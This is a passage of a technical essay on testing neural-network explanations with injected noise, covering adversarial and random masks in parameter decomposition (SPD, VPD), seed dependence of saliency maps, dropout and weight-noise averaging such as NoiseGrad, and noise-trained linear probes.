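People who hold the testing view use noise to check an explanation of the original network, whereas smoothing makes an explanation accurate by replacing that network with a different model. An explanation of one prediction usually implies that most of the network did not matter to that prediction. Removing the supposedly irrelevant parts at random, wholly or partly and in any combination, should therefore leave the output unchanged. If the output changes, the explanation has left out something that mattered.

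Researchers apply the same idea to pixels and to probes, but the strictest versions concern a network's internal parts. *Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 testing procedure, requires that any part an explanation treats as irrelevant can take any value it has on ordinary data. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found this much harder to satisfy than the usual test, which fixes each irrelevant part at its average value, and settled for the averages. Using averages checks only one altered network, while using random values checks many.

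### Splitting the weights and drawing the masks

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) builds the test into the search for an explanation. Its method, SPD, splits a trained network's weights into parts so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

It starts by writing each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Each rank-one part takes the component of the incoming activations along the direction v_c and outputs that amount along the direction u_c. There can be more parts than rows or columns, because a network can hold more mechanisms than it has neurons.

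Small auxiliary networks then predict the causal importance g_c of each part on the current input. An importance of 0 means that anyone could remove the part, completely or partly, without changing the output. An importance of 1 means that the whole part has to stay, and 0.25 means that up to three quarters of it can go. SPD tests these predictions by multiplying each part by a random mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, with r_c drawn evenly from 0 to 1.

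A part with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, while the mask for a part with importance 0 can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the parts and the predicted importances together to reduce four penalties:

- the difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts
- the change in output when random masks apply to every layer
- the change in output when random masks apply to one layer at a time
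- the size of the importances, Σ|g_c|ᵖ.

Without the last penalty, SPD could pass every test by giving all parts an importance of 1. One random set of masks per training step was enough.

The toy network f = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows why the combinations matter. Its ReLU has input weights (1, −1). At input (0.2, 0.8) the unit is off, and multiplying both weights by the same mask leaves it off, so as a single part they have importance 0. If a decomposition instead splits them into (1, 0) and (0, −1), removing both parts still leaves the output unchanged, but removing only (0, −1) gives the unit an input of 0.2 and raises the output from 0.8 to 1.0. That part therefore needs an importance of 0.25, just enough to keep the unit off. The penalty on importance favours the single part (1, −1), which matches what the unit computes. A test that removed both parts together would not detect a problem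 with the split.

### Toy models with known answers

Bushnaq and colleagues tried SPD on small networks trained for the purpose. One network compresses five input features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each feature uses its own column of the weight matrix, so the right decomposition has one part per column. SPD had 20 parts available and left 15 of them at practically zero. The other five matched the columns in direction, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000, and averaged 0.993 of their length. An older method, which estimated importance from gradients, had shrunk the parts to about 0.9 of the correct length.

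SPD did equally well with 40 features squeezed into ten numbers. The researchers also inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of the five-feature network. SPD split the matrix into two parts that together made it up, while the older method failed on this network.

A harder case was a network that uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. SPD split its input weights into 100 parts, one per function, and its output weights into 50 parts that the network needed together on every input. The older method had found about 100 separate parts in the output weights. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right, but they had not known the answer for those weights in advance, so the result shows only that the two methods disagree. SPD also found the expected parts in versions of the network spread over two and three layers, although those results depended on the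 seed.

### Ten thousand parts that cancel

Random masks expose a few large errors easily but can miss a great many small ones. Suppose an explanation treats 10,000 parts as irrelevant on some input. Half of them add 0.01 to the output and half subtract 0.01, so their total contribution is zero. Random masks rᵢ, drawn evenly from 0 to 1, change the output by

Σ cᵢ(rᵢ − 1) = Σ cᵢrᵢ,

because the contributions cᵢ sum to zero. Each mask has a variance of 1/12, so the variance of the change is 10,000 × 0.01² / 12 = 1/12, and its standard deviation is 0.29. The worst choice of masks keeps all 5,000 positive parts and removes all 5,000 negative ones, which moves the output by 50.

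Drawing more random masks hardly helps, since the largest change in a million draws would typically be about 1.4. Using the gradient works far better. The derivative of the output with respect to rᵢ is cᵢ, so a single gradient calculation shows which parts to keep and which to remove.

If there were two parts instead of 10,000, contributing +50 and −50, the worst change would still be 50, but a random pair of masks would typically move the output by about 20, so a few draws would reveal the problem. For n parts of equal size, half positive and half negative, the worst change is √(3n) times the typical random change. That ratio is 2.4 for two parts and 173 for 10,000. Random tests that work on toy models can therefore be much weaker on a language model.

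### Masks chosen to do the most damage

When Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues moved to language models in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), they found that if they trained a decomposition with random masks alone, a deliberate search could identify masks that made its predictions worse than random guessing. Their new method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), keeps the random masks and adds masks chosen to worsen the predictions most.

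The search for damaging masks uses the same formula as before, so it can weaken each part only as far as that part's predicted importance allows. It calculates how the change in output depends on each r_c, moves every r_c in the direction that increases the change, and keeps the values between 0 and 1. During training, VPD makes three such moves for every update to the decomposition and carries the r values over from one batch of text to the next, which saves computation. The random masks keep training from stalling early and make it cover average cases. VPD also penalizes parts that the network needs often, to favor decompositions that separate unrelated mechanisms.

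An appendix compares VPD with an otherwise identical control run without the adversarial masks. Adversarial training improved the masked model's predictions most when the r values were small, meaning little of the unimportant parts remained. Independent random draws almost never test this condition, because across thousands of parts they average close to one half, which leaves about half of the unimportant parts in place.

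The main experiment used a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD split the model's 24 weight matrices, excluding the word embeddings, into parts, about 10,000 of which were ever used. The model needed an average of 205 parts at each position in a text. The table gives the model's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better.

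| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 |
| Random masks | 2.84 |
| All parts of zero importance removed | 2.94 |

The original model had already reached 2.84 after about 27 per cent of its training computation, so the difference between 2.71 and 2.84 is more significant than it looks.

Deliberately chosen masks did much more harm. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the harm by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the original and masked models' probabilities for the next token and is zero when they are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67, according to the online version of the paper from Goodfire, the company behind much of this work.

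These figures are on a logarithmic scale. At 0.83, the masked model gives the tokens the original would choose about 44 per cent of their original probability, on a geometric average. At 25.3, it gives them about one hundred-billionth of their original probability. The low loss under random masks is therefore good evidence about the effect of typical removals, but it does not show that the "unimportant" parts are irrelevant in every combination.

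### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to explain single predictions. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They searched for a small set of parts that would still predict "her". When they tested sets only by removing the other parts, they found six parts in two neat pathways. One pathway carries the femaleness of "princess" forward, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. When they also required the set to predict "her" under random and adversarial masks, they needed 150 parts.

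The table shows the probability of "her" under each test. The masks in the first column are at their lowest permitted values, and the adversarial search took four steps.

| Parts in the explanation | Lowest masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Using random masks in the search did not solve the problem. The resulting set of 14 parts also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

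The six parts do influence the choice of pronoun. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with the six parts they had found for a matching sentence about a prince, the model predicted "his". But the six-part set leaves out other pathways that affect the prediction, including some that favour different words. Even without the adversarial test, one sign of this is that the set gives "her" a probability of 0.969, far above the original model's 0.586. The 150-part set resists damage much better, but it has the same fault, with a probability of 1.000, because the search rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the original.

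In a forum post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say that these results cast some doubt on most of the subnetworks others have found without adversarial tests. The doubt is reasonable, since most earlier searches used the kind of test that the six parts passed. But the direct evidence comes from only a few short prompts in one small model.

### How much resistance to demand

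Bushnaq and colleagues argue that an explanation should not have to resist every adversarial mask. A network can hold more circuits than neurons if the circuits overlap. The circuits not in use on an input then add small amounts of interference, which normally cancel like the 10,000 contributions above. The researchers would still like to call those circuits unimportant. But the worst masks remove only the negative interference, so an explanation that resisted them would have to include thousands of circuits that do nothing useful on that input.

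Their solution is to test one set of masks on a whole batch of inputs. Suppose we extend the cancellation example to 128 inputs and choose the sign of every contribution at random for each input. Masks tuned to a single input still move its output by about 50, but masks shared across all 128 can raise the average output by at most about 3.5. If each part's contribution instead has the same sign on every input, shared masks move all 128 outputs by 50. Sharing the masks is therefore a good way to distinguish a systematic omission from accidental interference.

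That argument also makes the language model's results look worse. The divergence of 25.3 came from masks shared across 128 passages of 512 tokens each, so interference specific to one passage is unlikely to explain it. The figure suggests that the decomposition has systematic faults, and Bushnaq and colleagues themselves expect that much better resistance is possible. However, small errors can grow as they pass through four layers, and the figure doesn't prove that any particular mechanism is missing.

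They also suggest judging resistance by removals someone might actually make. Someone trying to delete a model's knowledge of biology would remove parts that matter for biology, not a combination tuned to disrupt an unrelated sentence. This standard is sensible for editing but less satisfactory for explaining why the model gave an answer, because the claim that a part is irrelevant should hold whether or not anyone plans to remove it.

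Bushnaq and colleagues accept in a footnote that the inactive circuits are slightly involved, and call the shorter description mostly faithful rather than completely faithful. This is fair, but it leaves open how much unfaithfulness to accept. A decomposition can look adequate after 20 search steps and fail badly after 160, so researchers need to report the strength of the search with the result, just as users of SmoothGrad need to report σ.

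### Agreement between seeds and test conditions

A decomposition that passes a hard test can still change when it is retrained. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with five seeds, matched each part in one run with the most similar part in another, and averaged the cosine similarities. The averages were 0.52 for the directions that parts read from and 0.48 for those they write to, compared with about 0.13 for untrained parts. Transcoders, which replace a layer with a wide but sparsely active substitute, scored 0.81 when trained in the usual way, to copy each layer's output.

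Low agreement does not necessarily mean that a decomposition is wrong. The two-dimensional identity matrix can be split into one part along each axis, or into two parts along axes turned by 45 degrees. Both decompositions are exact, but their directions have a similarity of only 0.71. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) list the existence of more than one exact decomposition among several possible reasons for differences between seeds. They also list reasons that would indicate a problem, such as incomplete training, and connected layers that drift together away from the directions the original network uses.

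If arbitrary splits were the main reason for the disagreement, putting related parts back together should restore most of the agreement. In VPD's case, it raised the similarity only from 0.28 for rank-one parts to 0.32 for groups of them, although the researchers had not tuned the grouping carefully. They suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and they care more about faithfulness than about agreement between seeds. That priority is reasonable, but their adversarial results do not yet show that each of the five decompositions is faithful.

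Another comparison gives VPD better support. Some transcoders were trained to reproduce the model's final output, as VPD is, and then tested under different conditions. Those trained on the original model's activations increased the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on those activations, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when each layer also received the errors of the substitutes before it. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under all conditions. The transcoders had adapted to one test condition, and VPD's varied masks had made such adaptation harder.

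### What a passed test can miss

An explanation could score perfectly against adversarial masks and still be incomplete. Suppose a network uses two mechanisms, each of which produces the right answer on its own. An explanation that keeps only the first can label the second irrelevant, and no mask on the second will change the output as long as the first stays at full strength.

Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network to show this. They trained two attention layers to copy a number and randomly switched off one or the other during training, so that each learned to copy the number alone. Their decomposition then left out many of the attention parts. To look for duplicates that a decomposition has missed, they remove a part from the full network and from a version that contains only the explanation. If the removal does much more harm in the explanation-only version, something outside the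 explanation was probably compensating in the full network. They found preliminary signs of missing duplicates in a decomposition of how a language model handles CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages.

Masks also provide no information about the boundary between mechanisms that the network uses all the time. A part with importance 1 has a mask of 1, so the noise never changes it. In an online discussion of VPD, one of its developers acknowledged that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position in every text.

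Editing the model can also test an explanation. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-layer language model's response to just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". They chose two pairs of parts that seemed specific to one prompt or the other and swapped the directions the parts write to. The model then completed each prompt with the other's abbreviation, while its predictions on most other text barely changed. This is stronger evidence than a good score on the masks, because training had not optimised for the swap. But they tried the swap on only those two pairs, and short memorised phrases are an easy case.

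It is uncertain whether the approach works on much larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that VPD performed poorly on Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b, models with roughly two and eight billion parameters. Adding a penalty to make VPD's parts sparser did not help. VPD's developers say that several settings need careful tuning for each new model, so poorly chosen settings may partly explain these results.

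## Dropout and weight noise as averages over many networks

The four views of injected noise differ on whether the detail that averaging removes is an accident of one training run or part of what the particular network computes. It can be both. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data, and the correct output is their common value. A linear network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ gets every training example right as long as w₁ + w₂ = 1. Ordinary training corrects the sum of the weights but leaves their difference at its random starting value, so one seed may produce the weights (1, 0) and another (0, 1).

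The (1, 0) network relies on x₁ because of its seed, but that is how the network works, since changing x₂ alone does not change its output. Averaged over many seeds, the weights are (0.5, 0.5). This average is a fair description of the data, in which either input would do, but it misrepresents the (1, 0) network. People often treat dropout and weight noise as ways to get such an average without training more networks.

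### Dropout in training and at test time

Dropout switches off each unit with probability q and divides the values of the rest by 1 − q to keep the average the same. In training, it picks a new random set of units at every step. After training, all units stay on, so there is one fixed network and one map per input. Dropout in training therefore changes the network that the map describes.

In the two-input example, dropout on the inputs with q = 0.2 makes the average squared error proportional to

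(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + 0.25(w₁² + w₂²).

This is lowest when both weights are 0.44, whatever the seed. The raw gradient no longer depends on the training run, and it is still exactly right, because the network now uses both inputs, but the output is about 11 per cent too small.

That result relies on a linear network with a single best solution. In deep networks, dropout usually acts on hidden units, and training can end in many different solutions. There is little direct evidence on how dropout in training affects explanations. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) and *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) both studied explanations under dropout, but neither compared networks trained with and without it.

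A user can also leave dropout on after training and explain the same input many times. Each pass runs a different thinned version of the network, so the result is a spread of explanation maps. Researchers call this Monte Carlo dropout and often treat it as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which would weigh all the networks compatible with the training data.

### Why the average does nothing for a linear model

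For a linear model f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, the gradient under one dropout mask is wᵢdᵢ/(1 − q), where dᵢ is 1 if input i stays and 0 if it goes. Since dᵢ equals 1 with probability 1 − q,

E[wᵢdᵢ/(1 − q)] = wᵢ.

The average over masks is the original weight. The same holds for a deep network without nonlinear units, because the random factors along each path from input to output are independent and have mean 1. Any improvement in an averaged map must therefore come from nonlinearity. For the (1, 0) network, averaging over masks gives (1, 0), not the (0.5, 0.5) that retraining would give.

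The spread is hardly more informative. Its standard deviation is

|wᵢ| √(q/(1 − q)),

which is half the weight at q = 0.2 and the whole weight at q = 0.5, for every input alike. In the (1, 0) network the spread for x₂ is zero, because a zero weight stays zero under any mask. A user would conclude that x₂ certainly doesn't matter, although other seeds give networks that depend on it entirely.

In a nonlinear network, noise can also switch units on and off. One example is the toy network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at input A = (0.51, 0.50), with every weight multiplied by its own random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The unit is on in about 53 per cent of draws, and the average gradient is about (0.58, 0.53). SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gave (0.53, 0.47), so both kinds of noise divide the credit between the inputs. But raising both inputs by the same amount raises this network's output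 by that amount, so the two scores should add up to 1. SmoothGrad's scores do, while those from weight noise add up to 1.11. Weight noise inflates both scores because the unit is more likely to be on when, inside the ReLU, the random factor for x₁ is large and the one for x₂ is small.

Averaging a network's gradients over noisy weights gives the exact gradient of its output averaged over those weights, just as SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of the output averaged over noisy inputs. Both averaged functions differ from the original network.

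### NoiseGrad and FusionGrad

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, turned weight noise into a general method. NoiseGrad multiplies the trained weights Ŵ by random factors,

Wₘ = Ŵ · ηₘ, with ηₘ drawn from N(1, σ²I),

explains the same input with each noisy network, and averages the M maps. The idea came from an observation about SmoothGrad. At the usual settings, input noise is strong enough to reduce classification accuracy significantly, so many noisy copies must cross the decision boundary. Bykov and colleagues suggested that SmoothGrad works partly by collecting strong gradients from near that boundary, and that moving the boundary towards the image should have a similar effect. If they are right, cancelling a meaningless ripple is only part of what SmoothGrad does.

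To set σ, they increase it until accuracy has lost about 5 per cent of its lead over guessing:

1 − (ACC(σ) − ACC(∞)) / (ACC(0) − ACC(∞)) ≈ 0.05.

Here ACC(∞) is the accuracy of random guessing. A ten-class network with 98.5 per cent accuracy would fall to about 94.1 per cent. The rule is convenient, and in their tests the maps located objects better as noise increased to roughly that level, and worse beyond it. It guarantees that the noisy networks still classify well, but not that they rely on the same pixels as the original. For example, the (1, 0) and (0, 1) networks are equally accurate but use different inputs.

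FusionGrad also adds noise to the input. The user sets the input noise to 10 per cent, then raises the weight noise until the two together cause the 5 per cent drop. The method averages the maps from every combination of noisy input and noisy network. Ten of each were enough, for a total of 100 maps.

The main test used handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, so the background carried no information about the class. The table gives averages over 256 images for a small ResNet. Localisation is the share of top-ranked pixels that fell in a box around the digit. The box covered a quarter of the image. Faithfulness is the correlation between the total score of 32 random pixels and the change in output when those pixels are turned black.

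| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 |

FusionGrad cut max-sensitivity by 80 per cent but raised the faithfulness correlation by only 0.03. On ImageNet, with a larger ResNet, the correlation rose from 0.02 to 0.04, so none of these maps predicted the effect of blacking out pixels well. NoiseGrad and SmoothGrad located objects equally well on ImageNet. In a version of the test that replaces learned weights with random ones, maps from NoiseGrad and FusionGrad changed slightly less than SmoothGrad's, which makes them slightly closer to the constant map.

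Even the gain in stability did not appear in a later comparison. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, trained networks to identify the decade of a simulated world temperature map. On their fully connected network, neither SmoothGrad nor NoiseGrad was significantly more robust than the plain gradient. Bommer and colleagues suspect that the low signal-to-noise ratio of climate data made it hard to choose a good noise level. The plain gradient also left little room for improvement, scoring at least 0.85 for robustness on a scale where a random explanation scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Both the plain and noise-averaged gradients were less faithful than Integrated Gradients and LRP, which suggests that the choice of underlying method mattered more than the noise.

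### What changes when someone retrains the network

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured directly how much of a map belongs to one training run. They trained 30 networks of the same design on the same data with different seeds. For each image they took the mean map and the pixel-by-pixel standard deviation across the networks, and divided the overall size of the first by that of the second. A ratio above 1 means that the networks' common map is larger than the variation between them. These are the ratios for ImageNette:

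| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

SHAP, which divides the output among features by comparing many combinations of them, scored lowest. Thirty maps with nothing in common would still score about 0.18, because the mean of 30 random maps is never exactly zero. The raw gradient scored 0.59 on ResNet18, which means that only about a quarter of a typical map, measured by squared size, was common to all the networks. Yet the networks had nearly identical accuracies, between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent.

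The Integrated Gradients rows bear most directly on the dispute. If input noise mainly removed random effects of training, adding it should bring the networks' maps closer together. On ImageNette, it left the ratio about the same for two designs and lowered it for the third. On CIFAR10, it raised the ratio somewhat, from 0.74 to 0.79 for ResNet18 and from 0.74 to 0.88 for ResNet101. The figures come from different samples of images, only 50 for SmoothGrad, so small differences mean little. But most of the variation between seeds clearly remained after smoothing, as it did between Ye and Farnia's networks.

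To find the cause, Woerl and colleagues trained 20 small networks for each of many designs on pictures of clothing. Wider layers made the maps more consistent, while extra layers made them less so. Adding nonlinear steps, either ReLUs or max-pooling, reduced consistency the most. Abrupt switching is probably not the main reason, because VGG19 gave similar results on ImageNette when a smooth function replaced the ReLU. A nonlinear network can reach many different solutions, whereas the simplest linear designs have one best solution, and these gave the most consistent maps by a wide margin. Fixing the starting weights helped only partly, raising the ratio for ResNet18 from 0.69 to 0.83. The random order of the training images was still a source of variation.

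Some of the differences seemed to reflect which feature of the object each network used. In one example, hand-picked for its variability, two networks' gradients for a picture of a golf ball highlighted almost entirely separate areas. Woerl and colleagues say that such maps need not be wrong, though each may be an incomplete account of the data. They compared the maps only with one another and did not check whether the areas highlighted by only one network predicted how that network responds to changes in the image.

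Newer studies find the same dependence on the seed outside photographs. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) explained predictions about students on four online courses. Feature scores varied widely across five seeds for the model but much less across five seeds for the explanation method, with almost no variation on two of the courses. More random draws in the explanation would have reduced only the smaller source of variation. For tabular data, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.55 between the SHAP attributions of neural networks, lower than among linear models or among decision trees. Coarser comparisons are more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compared attributions by image region instead of by pixel, and most of its correlations were highly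 stable across seeds. Learned dictionaries also depend on the seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features that recurred fell from 91.8 to 54.5 per cent as the dictionaries grew from 512 to 32,768 features.

### Whether a dropout spread can replace retraining

Training 30 networks takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful if the spread of explanations from one network matched the spread over retrained ones. Bykov and colleagues applied LRP to 100 dropout versions of a network and computed percentiles of each pixel's relevance. A pixel with a positive 5th percentile had positive relevance in at least 95 per cent of the versions. In a photograph of a castle, ordinary LRP gave positive relevance to both the castle and a lamppost, but the 5th percentile was positive only for the castle.

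A test on 1,000 handwritten digits and 300 ImageNet photographs replaced pixels with random values in order of relevance and measured how fast the class score fell. The median map behaved much like a single ordinary LRP map, but the 5th percentile map was better at finding the most important pixels.

That is a real gain, but the percentile also depends on how many hidden units carry a contribution, so it is not quite a measure of uncertainty. Suppose two pixels each contribute 1 to the output of a linear network, one through a single hidden unit and the other equally through 100 units. With half the hidden units switched off at random, the first pixel's contribution is either 0 or 2, and its 5th percentile is 0. The second pixel's 5th percentile is about 0.84. In the original network, removing either pixel lowers the output by exactly 1. A low percentile can therefore mean that a contribution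 passes through few hidden units, even when it is as large and as certain to reappear after retraining as one with a higher percentile.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro compared dropout with separately trained networks on small photographs and faces. They also tested DropConnect, which switches off individual weights, and Flipout, which learns a distribution for each weight. They concluded from the maps that Guided BackProp gives confident explanations under all four methods. But Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided BackProp's maps barely change when the weights are randomized, so the maps may agree across networks simply because they hardly depend on the weights.

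Their deletion scores suggest another limit, which is that the spread across dropout maps adds little for ranking pixels. A deletion score measures how much of the class score remains as the top-ranked pixels are removed, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the Guided BackProp maps under dropout scored 0.32 on average over the ten classes, whether pixels were removed in order of their mean or their standard deviation. The spread was evidently large where the pixel scores were large, as in the linear calculation. The separately trained networks scored 0.55 with the mean and 0.54 with the standard deviation. These higher scores do not show that their maps are worse, because a deletion score also depends on how quickly the predictor being explained loses confidence when pixels are missing.

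Neither study checked whether the pixels with a wide dropout spread are the ones whose scores change most after retraining. The best evidence on this question concerns predictions. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, analysed a linear network that adds up K equal weights to reproduce the average ȳ of its training data. When K is large, the variance of its output under test-time dropout is approximately

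q ȳ² / (K(1 − q)).

The formula includes the dropout rate, the size of the network and the value to be predicted, but not the amount of training data or its variability. In the experiment, K was 500, ȳ was 10 and there were 3,200 training values. With q = 0.2, the dropout spread was 0.24 when the data had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.28 when it was 10. Retraining on fresh samples would move the average by about 0.018 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. The dropout spread was therefore about 14 times too large for the first dataset and about 1.5 times too large for the second. Retraining on the same data with a new seed would produce almost no spread, because this problem has a single solution.

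Architecture can affect the dropout spread just as much. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a small nonlinear network to output a constant. When the last layer had a bias term, training set the weights to zero and stored the constant in the bias, so dropout produced no spread. Without the bias term, there was a spread, and it grew with the dropout rate.

The dropout rate is usually chosen by convention. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) used 0.5, as Bykov and colleagues did for their digit network, and in a linear model that choice alone makes every score's spread as large as the score. In *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the method's poor calibration, compared with separately trained networks, to the dropout rate. Tuning the rate can correct the overall width of the spread, but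 not its pattern. The (1, 0) network's score for x₂ has no spread at any rate. Until someone compares the dropout spread pixel by pixel with the spread across separately trained networks, it is best read as a measure of how one network's map changes when parts of that network are dropped.

### What an average over networks explains

Averaging the maps of separately trained networks averages out the random effects of training. According to Woerl and colleagues, averaging 30 networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5 times, bringing it above 1 for every method they tested. The averaged gradient is the exact gradient of the networks' average output, so it explains the whole group accurately if people use the whole group. It still reflects the networks' common design and training settings, as well as any shared flaw in the data. The (0.5, 0.5) average in the two-input example is informative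 about the task because the task was all the seeds had in common.

An average over networks is therefore more suitable for the scientific uses that Ye and Farnia describe than for debugging, because a feature that only one network in 30 relies on may still be the reason for that network's answer.

NoiseGrad and test-time dropout do not fully serve either of these uses. They sample variations on one trained solution, so they cannot show what other solutions would have relied on, and the average they produce no longer describes the original network exactly. Given Woerl and colleagues' measurements, most of the fine detail in a raw gradient would probably not recur in another training run. This is a good reason to exclude that detail from claims about the data, but it can still belong in an explanation of the particular network.

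## Linear probes trained or tested with noise

A trained probe, like a trained network, can vary with the seed and the training examples. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports on 148 concepts for which a linear probe could classify every training example correctly, because the activations had far more dimensions than there were examples. Many different directions therefore fit the data perfectly. Adding noise to the activations during training selects one of them, which makes the probe easier to reproduce but does not show that the network uses that direction.

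### Noise as a penalty on the weights

Take a linear probe that predicts a label y from activations a as w·a, and train it with squared loss. Now add independent Gaussian noise ε, with standard deviation σ, to every activation. The expected loss on one example is

E[(w·(a + ε) − y)²] = (w·a − y)² + 2(w·a − y) E[w·ε] + E[(w·ε)²].

The middle term is zero because the noise has mean zero. The last term adds up one contribution of σ²wᵢ² for each activation, so

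E[(w·(a + ε) − y)²] = (w·a − y)² + σ²‖w‖².

Training on noisy activations, with unlimited draws of the noise, is therefore the same as training on clean ones with a penalty on the squared length of the weights, which is called ridge regression. More generally, Bishop (1995) proved in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that for any smooth network and small noise, the penalty is σ² times the squared derivatives of the output with respect to the input. For a linear probe, these derivatives are the weights. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes that the equivalence is exact for linear regression, so the noise need not be small.

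Many probes use logistic regression instead, which predicts a probability p. For these, Bishop's small-noise penalty becomes

σ² p(1 − p)‖w‖² / 2,

which almost vanishes when the probe is confident. If a probe can separate the classes perfectly, this formula would let the weights grow without limit. Actual noise does not, because it keeps pushing some examples across the boundary, and large weights make those mistakes expensive.

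### A stable probe on a direction the network ignores

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the activations are a = (1, 0.1)y. Any probe with w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 0) and (0, 10). As with the linear network trained on two equal inputs, the random starting weights decide which of these probes a seed produces. With noise of σ = 0.5, training minimises

(w₁ + 0.1w₂ − 1)² + 0.25(w₁² + w₂²),

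which has a single solution at about (0.79, 0.08). Every seed now leads to the same probe. Other noise levels change its length but not its direction, and logistic regression with the same noise gives (8, 0.8), which also points the same way.

Now suppose the network computes its output as 10a₂ and ignores a₁. The probe (0, 10) would match it exactly, but the noise-trained probe puts 99 per cent of its squared weight on a₁. The classes are 2 apart along a₁ but only 0.2 apart along a₂, where noise of 0.5 nearly hides the difference. Training with noise therefore favours the direction from which the label is easiest to decode, whether or not later layers use that direction.

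### When noise removes an accident

Noise can also help. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, look at a probe's weights along the principal components of the activations, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. In terms of noise, their formula for the weight along a component v is

w_v = cov(v, y) / (var(v) + σ²).

A linear probe trained without noise can give a large weight to a component that hardly varies if the component has a tiny covariance with the label, even an accidental one.

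Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the label has a standard deviation of 1. The network uses a component with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.8 with the label. Another component has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is unrelated to the label, but in a sample of this size their covariance is typically about 0.0001. Without noise, the probe's weights are 0.8 for the first component and 0.0001/0.0001 = 1 for the second. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1, they are 0.79 and 0.01. In a layer with thousands of such low-variance components, a probe trained without noise could point almost entirely away from the direction the network uses.

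In both examples, noise shifts the probe's weight from directions in which the activations vary little to directions in which they vary more. This helps if the low-variance directions contain chance patterns in the sample and hurts if the network uses one of those directions. Similarly, SmoothGrad averages out rapid variation in the gradient, which helps if that variation is irrelevant and hurts if the network depends on it.

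With very strong noise, each weight becomes proportional to the covariance between its activation and the label, and the probe points along the difference between the average activations of the two classes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes this direction as a stable property of each task and layer, while the weights of ordinary probes varied with the training questions. In *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues inserted concepts such as a timestamp into images and measured how the activations changed. The difference between class averages matched that change better than classifier weights did, although the weights separated the classes better. But the change in activations includes parts that later layers ignore. In the two-direction example, the difference between the averages is (2, 0.2), which again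 points mostly along a₁.

### Noise as a measuring tool

Noise can also be used to measure how robust a trained probe is. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trains a probe on clean activations, adds noise to the test activations, and finds the smallest noise level σ that brings accuracy below 60 per cent, called the critical noise. If an example lies on the correct side of a linear probe's boundary, a distance m from it, the probe still classifies the example correctly with probability Φ(m/σ), so critical noise mainly depends on how far the examples are from the boundary.

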